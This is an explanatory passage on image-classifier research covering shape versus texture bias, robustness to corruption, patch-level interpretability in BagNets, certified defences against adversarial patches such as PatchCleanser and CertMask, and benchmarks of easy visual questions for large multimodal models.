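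- On corrupted images, shape bias didn't predict accuracy among these same networks.
- Under adversarial attack, the best networks had a shape bias of about 0.5. All of them were adversarially trained, so the training could explain this result.

Classifiers with some ability to use high frequencies also did better on everything except adversarial attacks, which suggests that fine detail isn't only a source of errors. Shape bias seems to help mainly when the surface of an object changes, as one would expect.

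*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found a similar trade-off among networks trained with different image alterations. Networks with a stronger shape bias were usually more accurate on images whose style had been changed and less accurate on noisy images.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), training that began with silhouettes raised both shape bias and accuracy on 17 sets of altered images. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) also tries to make networks robust to corruption by increasing their shape bias. But a method that raises both shape bias and robustness doesn't show that one causes the other. Lu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than networks trained on their imitation of infant vision,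 so resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't require an especially high shape bias.

The Configural Shape Score might predict robustness better than shape bias does, but the evidence for it is also correlational. None of these studies changed a network's use of configuration while keeping the variety of its training images the same.

### The best cue depends on the object

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, asked whether shape is even the more informative cue. They took 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of manufactured object from ImageNet, with about 1,300 images of each. For shape, they trained ResNet-50s on edge drawings and on maps that suppress repetitive patterns. For texture, they shuffled the pieces of each photograph in grids of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 or 16 by 16. The table gives results for networks trained on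 animals or manufactured objects alone:

| | Shape only | Texture only |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, clean images | 69% | 74% |
| Animals, corrupted images | 25% | 28% |
| Manufactured objects, clean images | 71% | 62% |
| Manufactured objects, corrupted images | 34% | 19% |

Texture was somewhat better for animals, and shape was much better for manufactured objects. Training on both groups together gave almost the same results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a manufactured object's shape follows from its function, whereas a zebra and a horse have nearly the same outline, but only the zebra has stripes.

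However, their "texture" includes some local shape, since a piece of a 4 by 4 grid can contain a whole eye or ear. The advantage for animals could come partly from small contours rather than fur. Even so, the advantage shows that the layout of the whole object isn't always the best evidence. Burgert and colleagues found that colour matters for stained tissue and surface pattern for satellite images of farmland. A classifier that ignored these in favour of global shape would do worse on such images.

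Qiu and colleagues then trained two networks on all 128 categories. In one, half of the photographs on average became shape images, and in the other, half became shuffled images. These averages follow from their results for each kind of corruption:

| Corruption | Trained with shape images | Trained with shuffled images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 kinds) | 30.0% | 20.1% |
| Blur (4 kinds) | 42.2% | 44.9% |
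| Snow, frost, fog and brightness | 54.8% | 44.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Low contrast, pixelation and compression | 55.5% | 50.4% |

The shape-trained network was better overall but worse on blur and on elastic distortion, which stretches and bends the picture. This makes sense for a network that learned from thin, sharp lines, since blur softens them and stretching moves them. A network that learned coarse silhouettes might do much better on blur.

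Greater reliance on shape went with better results on noisy images here but worse results in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. The effect of this reliance on robustness therefore seems to depend a lot on which training images produced it.

### Evidence that a person can check

Small features make a classifier's answer easier for people to check. Suppose a network built like a BagNet detects disease in photographs of the retina by averaging the scores of 576 patches, each 33 pixels wide. If most of the evidence for disease comes from five patches, the program can mark them, and a doctor can see whether they show bleeding or just a reflection from the camera. Because the final score is exactly the average of the patch scores, a map of the patch scores includes all the evidence the network used.

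A map of a ResNet-50's local scores is harder to check because each score can depend on the whole image, and an occlusion map depends on the cover used to hide parts of the image.

A patch map shows where the evidence is, but not why the network gave a patch a high score. This kind of network may also miss a disease whose sign is the distance between two structures or the overall size of an organ, because no single patch contains that evidence.

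### A limit on what one region can change

A small receptive field also limits how many local scores an altered region can affect. Xiang and colleagues give the width of the affected area, counted in positions of the network's final grid:

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the width of the altered patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a 224-pixel image. BagNets have a position every 8 pixels, and ResNet-50 has one every 32 pixels:

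| Network | Receptive field | Local scores | Scores the patch can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 676 | 36 (5%) |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 576 | 64 (11%) |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 49 | 49 (100%) |

This isn't enough for a guarantee if the network averages its scores, because one extreme score can still decide the answer. A guarantee is possible if each position casts one vote instead. If 350 of BagNet-17's positions vote for "dog" and 240 for "cat", the worst possible patch turns 36 dog votes into cat votes. That leaves 314 for "dog" and 276 for "cat", so no patch of this size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or location.

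A patch that affects k votes can reduce the lead by at most 2k, so any lead larger than 2k is safe. With BagNet-33, a patch can affect 64 votes, so a lead of 110 would not be enough.

Voting discards how strong each score is. The method of Xiang and colleagues keeps this information:

1. For each class, set all negative local scores to zero.
2. Find the window of w by w positions with the most evidence for that class.
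3. Remove this window and add up the remaining scores.
4. Choose the class with the highest sum.

If an attacker puts a huge amount of false evidence for "cat" into the patch, step 2 finds it and the program removes it. If the false evidence is weaker than the evidence in another window, the program removes that window instead, which lowers the sum for "cat" by at least as much as the attacker raised it. Either way, the final sum for "cat" can't exceed the evidence for "cat" outside the patch.

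The true class can lose the evidence from two windows, the one the attacker altered and the one the program removes. If it still has more evidence than every other class wherever the patch is placed, the answer is guaranteed to be correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with this guarantee.

On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes and with patches covering 2% of the image, this method gave the following results:

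| Network | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 86.0% |

Larger receptive fields raise ordinary accuracy but let the patch affect more scores, so the medium-sized field performed slightly better than the others. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the defended BagNet-17 had an accuracy of only 54.6% without a patch, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy was 26.0%.

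### Guarantees without small features

Later defences mask parts of the picture itself, so they work with any classifier. PatchCleanser, from 2022, uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a given size. It classifies the picture under each mask and adds a second mask when the answers disagree. If the classifier gives the right answer for the clean picture under every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the final answer.

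*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet images without a patch and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Part of its lead over the BagNets comes from stronger classifiers, which it can use because it doesn't restrict their receptive fields. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks, and its certified accuracy was up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

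These methods require redundant features, but the features don't have to be small. The classifier has to recognise the object whichever region is hidden, so a classifier that needed to see every part of the object would get no guarantee.

Traffic signs are a difficult case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested the original PatchCleanser against patches covering 2.4% of the image. It certified only 1.7% of the images with a wide CNN and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. The networks often failed on masked signs even without an attack. Training them on masked signs raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, so the visible parts usually contained enough information, but the networks hadn't learned to rely on them. The tests used 2,000 images because each one took 666 runs of the classifier, and they didn't include physical stickers on real signs.

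### Simple visual questions for current models

The largest current models answer questions about images with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, some with images and some with text alone. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one variant correctly also answers the others correctly.

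Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

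Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. The researchers chose the original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models got them wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found more severe weaknesses on a different set of visual tasks. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra all failed on 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. Counting was especially hard, with accuracies between 4.6% and 27.5%.

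Neither benchmark tests feature scale. A model could miscount the mugs because it relies on small fragments, but also because it loses fine detail when processing the image, counts one mug twice, or misreads the question. To find out whether feature scale is responsible, researchers would have to change the arrangement or surface of the mugs while keeping the question the same.
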